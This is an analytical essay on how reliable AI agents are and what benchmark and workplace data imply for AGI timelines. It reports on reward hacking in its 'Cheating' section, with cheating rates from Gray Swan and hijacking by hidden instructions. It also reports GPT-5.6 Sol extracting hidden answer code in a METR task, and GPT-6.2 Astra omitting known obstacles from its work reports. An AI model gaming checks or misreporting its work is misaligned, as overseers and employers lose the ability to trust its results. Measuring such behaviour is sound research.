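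Agents also became much better at following rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku broke at least one of the airline's rules in about 33% of its runs, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The most common breach across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5's breaches were about as serious on average as Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

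The robustness results surprised the researchers. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each request as a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. Given these versions, 13 of the agents lost 8% to 34% of their accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy, which would lower its score from 68.5% to about 53%.

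Those figures probably overstate the contrast. The researchers made 20% of tool calls go wrong, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with better odds of success each time. At those odds, only about 2% of calls end in a failure the agent must handle. The rewording test may also have been harsher than intended, because GPT-4o could have dropped or blurred a detail that the answer depended on while rewording a task. An automatic filter removed only stray formatting and very short versions.

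Even so, the difference between the two benchmarks makes sense. An airline agent has only a few actions available, so a clumsy request usually leads to the same booking change as a clear one. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

### What an employer could count on

The consistency score does not show most of the progress that matters to someone using the agent. GPT-5.5's tau-bench results show this because they are detailed enough to calculate both pass^k (success on all k attempts) and pass@k (success on at least one). Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an average score of 0.829, which is possible only if 21 of the 26 tasks had the same outcome on every attempt and five did not. The same calculation for its predecessor, using Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench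 (airline, clean)*, gives 20 tasks with the same outcome every time and six without. Both models' figures fit three attempts per task, not the five in the protocol.

Combined with the accuracy figures, this leaves two possibilities for each model. GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks every time and 23 or 24 at least once, so its pass^3 was about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%. GPT-5.2 had solved 12 or 13 every time and 18 or 19 at least once. In just over four months, the number of tasks OpenAI's model solved every time rose by roughly half, while the number with mixed results fell by one. Outcome consistency barely moved because it reflects only the mixed results. With 26 tasks, a difference of one could easily be chance, but a gain of about six is less likely to be.

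When tau-bench was new, the best agents succeeded on fewer than half of its retail tasks in a single run, and on fewer than a quarter in all eight runs, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*. These figures are not directly comparable with the three-run airline results, because the tasks differ and eight successes is a tougher standard than three, but they show how large the gap between single and repeated success used to be.

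The remaining gap is a problem for an airline. On about a fifth of the tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, with nothing changed between them. Two customers with the same request could get different answers, and the airline could not tell from a successful trial which requests were at risk.

### Why METR's repeated runs agree more often

The most consistent agents in the Princeton tests by Rabanser and colleagues were about as consistent as METR's, whose repeated runs all had the same result in 83% of cases. The two studies use different scales, which explains much of the apparent conflict between METR's result and the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues report. An average outcome consistency of 0.84 means that between 75% and 83% of tasks had the same result every time, depending on how evenly results were split on the other tasks. For GPT-5.5 on tau-bench,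 the figure was 81%.

GPT-5.5 on GAIA was an exception. Its score of 0.60 implies that it got the same result in every run on between 38% and 58% of the questions. GAIA agents work on the live web, where a search can return different pages between runs, so some of this variation may come from the websites. But several other agents also used the live web and were more consistent.

The mix of tasks also affects how consistent agents appear. METR's tasks range from minutes to more than eight hours of human work, and its records include both weak and strong models. Many of its runs therefore pair an agent with a task that is far too easy or far too hard for it, and repeated runs of such pairs nearly always have the same outcome. The GAIA agent that failed 87% of the time was consistent for the same reason. Agents are least consistent on tasks near the limit of their ability. If they improve,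 they can become reliable at tasks they now do inconsistently, but they will be unreliable at the harder tasks newly within their reach.

### How far the study's conclusion can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps, for each benchmark. A different scaffold could change the results considerably, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. They used OpenAI's Chat Completions interface instead of the newer Responses interface, which may have affected GPT-5.5 in particular.

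Another weakness of their comparison across years is that it could miss some real progress in consistency. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, so any variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and do not offer that setting, so these ran with the defaults. The researchers are right, though, that the setting also makes the other models look steadier than they would be in ordinary use.

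The researchers acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgment. A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time. An auditor would value that, but a customer who gets the right refund each time would not care whether the steps differed. The decision to exclude accuracy from the reliability score had the largest effect. One agent that answered 25.7% of GAIA questions correctly has an overall reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 76.2%. Agents may therefore have become more useful without supervision since 2024, even though their reliability scores have barely changed.

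The study is more convincing on particular skills than on the overall trend. It gives good evidence that agents remain sensitive to wording on open-ended tasks and often fail to identify which of their answers are wrong. Both weaknesses count directly against agents meeting the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's definition of AGI.

### Cheating

A failed task is less dangerous when the failure is visible. Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, and the failure looks like a success. An agent that did this every time would have an excellent pass^k score without completing any of the tasks.

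Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often AI models cheat in 25 scenarios and published the rates in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Musk expects the Grok series to reach AGI with its next major version, and cheating about half the time is a serious problem for that claim under any definition of AGI that involves trusting the system.

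Astra is one of the most capable models available and had the lowest cheating rate, so cheating does not have to increase with capability. But even at a low rate, the risk accumulates, because agents meet opportunities to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work", according to Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent would have a 50% chance of cheating at least once after about 86 opportunities, or after about 17 if the risk were 4.1%.

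Those odds assume the risk is the same for every kind of work. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, an average of 0.8% could also mean that Astra cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. An employer could then avoid using Astra for that kind of work. Gray Swan also built the scenarios to offer a chance to cheat, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would fake ordinary jobs.

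Models that did well on one of the company's tests did not always do well on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the figure at 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 tests with Nvidia, but it says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Rabanser and colleagues tested only accidental faults, so their robustness scores don't measure resistance to these attacks.

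### False statements presented as fact

In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 AI users, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern was unreliability. This included hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the work of checking for them.

The Princeton safety scores on GAIA probably understate this problem. All 15 agents complied with the full set of safety rules, including one against stating false information as fact, in at least 98% of cases. Yet one of these agents answered 87% of the questions wrongly. It may have admitted failure or left the work unfinished in some of those cases, but GPT-4o, which judged compliance from the record of each run, more likely missed many false answers.

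Hallucination rates are hard to compare because a model can lower its rate by answering fewer questions. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions they were unsure about, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more. Those models are several generations old, and OpenAI said at the time that its newly released GPT-5 hallucinated substantially less, so the rates should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

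The trade-off still matters for autonomy because a person has to do the work when a model declines a question and find the error when it guesses wrong. Developers can train a model to decline more questions, but this saves labor only if those are the ones it would otherwise get wrong. The discrimination scores on GAIA, between 0.57 and 0.80, suggest that the models released up to May 2026 could identify such questions only roughly.

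### Whether enough capability would make agents reliable

An agent that never fails is automatically consistent, so someone who believes the companies' dates could accept all of these results and still expect better models to fix the problem. Rabanser and colleagues answer that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that agents are far from perfect. They expect this to remain true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two equally accurate ones can differ as Agents A and B did, with one failing at random and the other always on the same tasks.

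Their answer is right about the agents they tested but too strong as a general rule, because high accuracy guarantees high consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², however its failures are spread. That minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, so today's agents can still be very inconsistent, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

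The point about harder benchmarks also applies better to research than to most jobs. Rebooking a flight does not become more difficult because models have improved. An agent could become dependable at enough existing office work to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter while still failing unpredictably on problems at the edge of its ability. But accuracy on a fixed test can't guarantee that the agent will cope with different wording or a changed website. Rewording the tasks did not reduce GPT-5.5's accuracy on tau-bench, but it reduced its accuracy on GAIA by 9%, and much real work is more like GAIA.

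None of these scores gives a date for AGI. The Princeton measures have a maximum of 1, so they can't keep doubling as time horizons can, and nobody has established what score an AGI would need or how quickly agents approach it. The newest models in the study also predate Astra, so the results can't show whether Brockman was right in September. Running the same protocol on current models would at least show whether discrimination and tolerance of rewording on open-ended tasks have started to improve as quickly as accuracy. But that protocol limits each GAIA task to ten minutes and each tau-bench task to five, whereas the automated researcher OpenAI has promised for March 2028 would have to run large projects without a person in charge.

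## How fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing

A time horizon can keep doubling, unlike the Princeton scores, which can't exceed 1, so forecasters can extend the trend from past models to a future date. METR's chart of time horizons has become perhaps the best-known evidence for short AGI timelines. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether such systems are coming.

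The most widely circulated version uses the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is more relevant to whether the companies' systems are becoming reliable as well as capable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Models now master most benchmarks within a year or two, and researchers then write harder ones whose scores can't be compared with the old scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by putting very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take humans.

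The original set included 66 short pieces of software development work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The longer tasks, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take up to 16 hours. A program can score every task.

METR pays people to attempt most of the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

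An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Software and human reviewers check for cheating, and METR normally counts attempts in which the agent cheated as failures.

In the last step, METR fits a curve. It assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is then h / 4^(1/b), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. METR reads both horizons off the same curve and does not measure the 80% horizon separately, so an error in b makes the ratio wrong too.

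The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, some of which an agent completes far more reliably than others. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

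METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This limits what the chart can show about jobs. A payroll clerk's year is mostly short tasks, many of them probably well within current horizons. Whether an agent could replace the clerk depends more on how often it gets a ten-minute task wrong than on how long a task it can complete.

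### From two seconds to 27 hours

METR estimates that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds in 2022, GPT-4 about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour in February 2025. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The longest horizon in the November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues was 27 hours.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 would have grown to about eight hours by November 2026, less than a third of what METR reported. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the paper was evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts. That was a fair reading of a seven-month doubling time, but it is much harder to defend now that METR's figure is 3.6 months.

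The measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the task lengths for 14 models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a margin of error from 107 to 161. The new set lowered the estimated task length for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which increased the measured growth between the two models. For the period since 2024, the new set gave a doubling time of 89 days. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the 89-day and 131-day estimates.

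*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and says this pace suggests a median of three years to AGI. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is still tenfold a year, so it shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

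The headline time horizon grew from 12 hours in February to 27 in November. That is only slightly more than one doubling in nine months, while the stated pace implies two and a half. But METR added new and harder tasks between the two estimates, and the February estimate, for Opus 4.6, was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of that interval, growth since then has been close to the stated pace.

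In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a central range of 15 to 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had covered so much of the distance to 24 hours in a few weeks. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast.

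### Whether the 80% horizon is keeping up

Optimists who treat the reliability gap as a delay, in Ord's sense, are assuming that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. The 2025 paper supports this assumption. It found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the two doubling times were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026 amid alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus agrees that the 80% graph looks much like the 50% one, only far lower. But he objects that the key problem with these systems is reliability, which a graph of 50% success does not measure. He is right about any single point on the graph, but whether he is right about the trend depends on whether the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is growing.

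A comparison of two Claude models suggested that reliability was quickly falling behind task length. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was less than 4 times its 80% horizon. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11.

Most of that difference disappears on the newer set of tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is 6.0 and Opus 4.5's is 7.6. The table gives METR's estimates on that set for the most important models up to April 2026.

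| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 min | 57 s | 6.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 38 min | 6 min | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
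| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

The ratio stayed between 5 and 7 up to GPT-5, then became erratic. It rose from 5.0 to 10.3 in the ten months to Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month as Opus 4.6, has the lowest ratio in the table. Some of the older figures predate METR's March correction to its fitting software, which generally raised 80% horizons, so those older ratios are probably a little too high. The ratio may therefore have risen slightly since 2025, but the evidence is weak.

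The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks higher. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Gemini has the longer 80% horizon. If these estimates are right, an employer who can easily check results and try again should prefer Opus, while one who mostly has to accept the first result should prefer Gemini.

Even if the ratio really did widen, it would delay the companies only a little. A ratio of 6 is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at the current pace, and a ratio of 10 is 3.3 doublings, or a year. When horizons doubled every seven months, a ratio of 6 meant a delay of a year and a half. The delay has therefore roughly halved, even though agents have not become more reliable relative to the longest tasks they can do.

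So far, models have started completing tasks of a given length 80% of the time about a year after they could do so 50% of the time. They reached 38 minutes at 50% in December 2024 and passed that length at 80% eleven months later, with Gemini 3 Pro. The delay was 12 months both for one-hour tasks, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached at 50%, and for two-hour tasks, which o3 reached at 50%. If this continues, agents will complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time by the second half of 2027.

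OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028. If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the 50% horizon is 6 to 10 times the 80% horizon, AI would by then complete tasks of 60 to 100 hours, or one and a half to two and a half working weeks, 80% of the time. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the 80% horizon would be 13 to 22 hours. At the faster pace, OpenAI could plausibly argue that its system will carry out sizable pieces of research, though it would fail at one in five.

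### The uncertainty in the longest horizons

The estimates become less precise as models improve, because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. The January update doubled the number of tasks longer than eight hours, but only to 31, and most of their lengths were estimates. The update lowered the top of Opus 4.5's margin of error from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But three months later METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks, so the table gives only a minimum for Mythos Preview.

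Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. Cotra did not take the central estimate literally. The interval is a strong reason to doubt any ranking of the latest models, but it casts less doubt on the trend, which is based on many models and a rise from seconds to hours. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is about five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's central horizon estimate from a year earlier.

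In June, METR (2026) had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts (with an interval from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work), and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

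The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 16 months of progress, so the scoring rule mattered more than most differences between models. The strict rule is the right one for someone deciding whether to trust an agent, but it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating.

The November report uses tasks that METR estimates would take people much longer than the old ones. That should give better measurements of models with time horizons above 16 hours. But paying skilled people to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, so the lengths of the hardest tasks will probably remain partly guesswork.

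Witkin adds that METR's human testers were a very small and unrepresentative group. METR accepts that its contractors, who were new to the work, probably took longer than an expert would, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of a new hire's work. Overestimating task times in this way would distort the doubling time only if the error grew with the length of the task.

### Tasks with checkable answers

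A more serious problem for the AGI dates is that the METR tasks on the chart differ from ordinary jobs. Witkin lists several differences, which METR acknowledged in 2025. A program can score every result, which rules out most questions of judgment. No task involves dealing with another agent, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

METR does not claim that its results carry over unchanged to real work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the changes that recent agents had written and that had passed all the tests. If the same share applied to METR's own tasks, only about 50% of an agent's work would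 be usable even if it passed every test, so it could not reach 80% at any task length. The true limit is probably higher, because the agents in that study could not respond to the maintainers' comments as a human contributor would. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, agents' horizons on real research work inside the companies are also far shorter than on tests.

METR responds to the criticism that it tests only software by arguing that other fields show similar growth from different starting points. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to existing benchmarks in areas including self-driving and computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

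OpenAI's charter sets its standard for AGI at most economically valuable work, so those differences matter a great deal. Suppose the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundred times shorter than for software, about 16 minutes instead of 27 hours, which is a gap of 6.6 doublings. If the office-work horizon grows as fast as the software one, it will reach 27 hours in two years. At the old seven-month doubling rate, it will take nearly four. Hassabis's 2028 or 2029 is therefore compatible with a low starting point, unless growth is also slow.

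Growth is probably slower on tasks whose results are hard to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warned that the speedup might not extend to hard-to-check tasks, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can verify the answers.

METR included some tasks of that kind in its November report. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but over a year their grade for the designs rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 among the models at the higher level. In the other,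 models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

That is progress on a skill that an automated researcher would need, but it has no established doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Extending the software trend to AGI assumes that judgment improves at a similar pace, which METR's data can't yet confirm or refute.

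### The missing 99% figure

Marcus also points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99% success. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it has too few tasks, as Hamilton noted, and because a handful of broken tasks could decide the result. If an agent is marked as failing two tasks in a hundred, but one of those failures is due to a faulty scoring program, its measured failure rate is double the true one.

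An estimate of the task length a model can complete with 99% reliability would be unstable. Under the curve's formula, that length is h / 99^(1/b). For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, it is about 16 minutes if the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% horizon, and about 47 seconds if it is ten times shorter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, released in the same month, had ratios close to those two values. Ord and Hamilton found that other curves give different answers.

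METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar to each other. But rare failures may have other causes, such as ambiguous instructions or careless slips, and these may not become rarer as quickly as models learn to do longer tasks. METR's data give the optimists good reason to treat unreliability as a delay of about a year for work where one failure in five is acceptable. METR has not measured how long the delay would be for work such as payroll, where one failure in a hundred is too many.

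## How often AI agents succeed at real research work

OpenAI records how often AI agents finish the work its own researchers give them, which tests their usefulness more directly than METR's benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

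Both rates grew quickly but are far below what the benchmark implies. Two days later, Kinniment and colleagues reported an agent with a 27-hour horizon. On METR's curve, such an agent would complete a three-hour task 80% to 90% of the time.

### How OpenAI sampled, timed and judged the tasks

OpenAI described its method in an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). The tasks come from real sessions in which members of its research organization used coding agents. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories, judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Those times are estimates, unlike most of METR's. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

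Most of these choices probably make the agents look better than they are. Researchers decide what to delegate, and they presumably keep the work they expect an agent to do badly. High-level planning, for instance, made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Tasks with a clear outcome are also likely to be easier for AI than tasks without one.

An AI judge may also score work too highly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. That judge had to inspect design files in professional software, which agents do badly. A judge of research code can read logs and test results, so OpenAI's error is probably smaller. Still, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*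 (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. This problem may be worse with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as the November figures, because OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The September and November posts also count successes differently. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a researcher had intervened, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The November rates are for agents working on their own, and OpenAI updated its method between the two posts, so only the November series gives a fair comparison between March and October.

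### Which kinds of work succeed

Success varied far more by type of work than the averages suggest. Some rates in the table come from OpenAI's summary. The others come from the November post, as reported by TechRadar and by *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The rows mix broad categories with specific tasks, so they may overlap.

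| Type of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Agents did best at watching, explaining and reporting, and worst at building things that other systems depend on. Inference code has the lowest success rate in the table, even though programmers can test it at least in part, so ease of checking can't fully explain what agents do well.

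Because success rates vary so much between types of task, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Between January and August, researchers notably increased their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two types with the highest success rates. If monitoring replaced inference code in a fifth of all delegated tasks, the average would rise by 11 percentage points, nearly half of the increase from 23% to 46%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain.

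### Google's chart and Epoch AI's test

Google DeepMind published a similar chart in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* lists this assessment of automation inside the company as new to the report.

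In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could do his job. The AI failed every task he set, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test that Epoch built afterward. It uses work that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models have to find context and use tools as an employee would. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

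The first round covered six models and 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet". The top two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in a second round in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so an employer could not have used the index to choose between them. Hong found that the models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap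 for an agent that has to decide when it has finished.

An average score of 82% can be consistent with completing no task acceptably. If an acceptable article has to meet ten independent criteria and the model meets each one 82% of the time, only about one article in seven will meet all ten. A draft that falls short may still save an editor hours. But 11 tasks from one small organization can't establish a success rate for office work in general, and Epoch's standard may be stricter than many employers'. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center.

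### Naam's 16 minutes

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks forecasts should be based on records like these instead of benchmark charts. He had already argued against a sudden "intelligence explosion" in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). In November, he used OpenAI's and Google's data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He estimated 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

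To estimate horizons from benchmarks, Naam used a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled about every five ECI points, so a model's score gives a rough estimate of its horizon. His estimates were about 8.8 hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the horizon in the company's records, and about 6.2 hours for Google, 41 times longer. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

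Part of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation on the benchmark side. Based on METR's recent ratios between 50% and 80% horizons, its 27-hour figure would correspond to an 80% horizon of between 2.7 and 6.8 hours. OpenAI's 16 minutes is still 10 to 25 times shorter.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check on the 16-minute figure. The table is based on the type of curve METR uses, fitted to the two rates for each month. Each group of tasks is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

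| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The October result matches Naam's partly by luck, because he raised his figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and the table includes no such adjustment. The 50% horizon is the more reliable of the two because it lies close to the data. It is about one-twelfth of METR's 27 hours, a much smaller gap than the one Naam emphasizes at 80% success.

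### Whether the comparison is fair

METR (2025) had already conceded much of Naam's point, warning that benchmarks may overstate how useful AI is in practice if it is much better at tasks a program can score. Naam acknowledges this and praises METR for working to improve its tests. They disagree about how much of the gap comes from weaker agents and how much from different ways of counting.

One difference is that the people timed for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* were new to each task, so they probably took longer than a researcher working on familiar code would. Naam cites an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster than METR's participants, but replies that the gaps he found are "not a mere ten-fold".

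He dismisses the tenfold factor too quickly. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert who knows the code, 16 minutes of that person's time could equal two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale. The 8.8-hour figure would then be 3.3 times as long rather than 33 times, a gap that would take about six months to close at the current pace METR measures, rather than 18. At 50% success, a tenfold correction would remove nearly the whole gap.

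But ten is the top of the range. OpenAI describes its measure only as "the estimated time a human would take", without saying whether that human already knows the code. If the classifier's estimates were based on an ordinary programmer, the correction should be small. OpenAI could find out by timing some of its researchers on a sample of the tasks.

Vague instructions matter less. No agent could reach 100%, because some requests are unclear or impossible and sometimes the agent's tools are broken. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an allowance for this. The raw rates suggest that even a large allowance would leave the horizon far below the benchmark estimate of 8.8 hours. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible for anyone, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes, a twelfth of that estimate.

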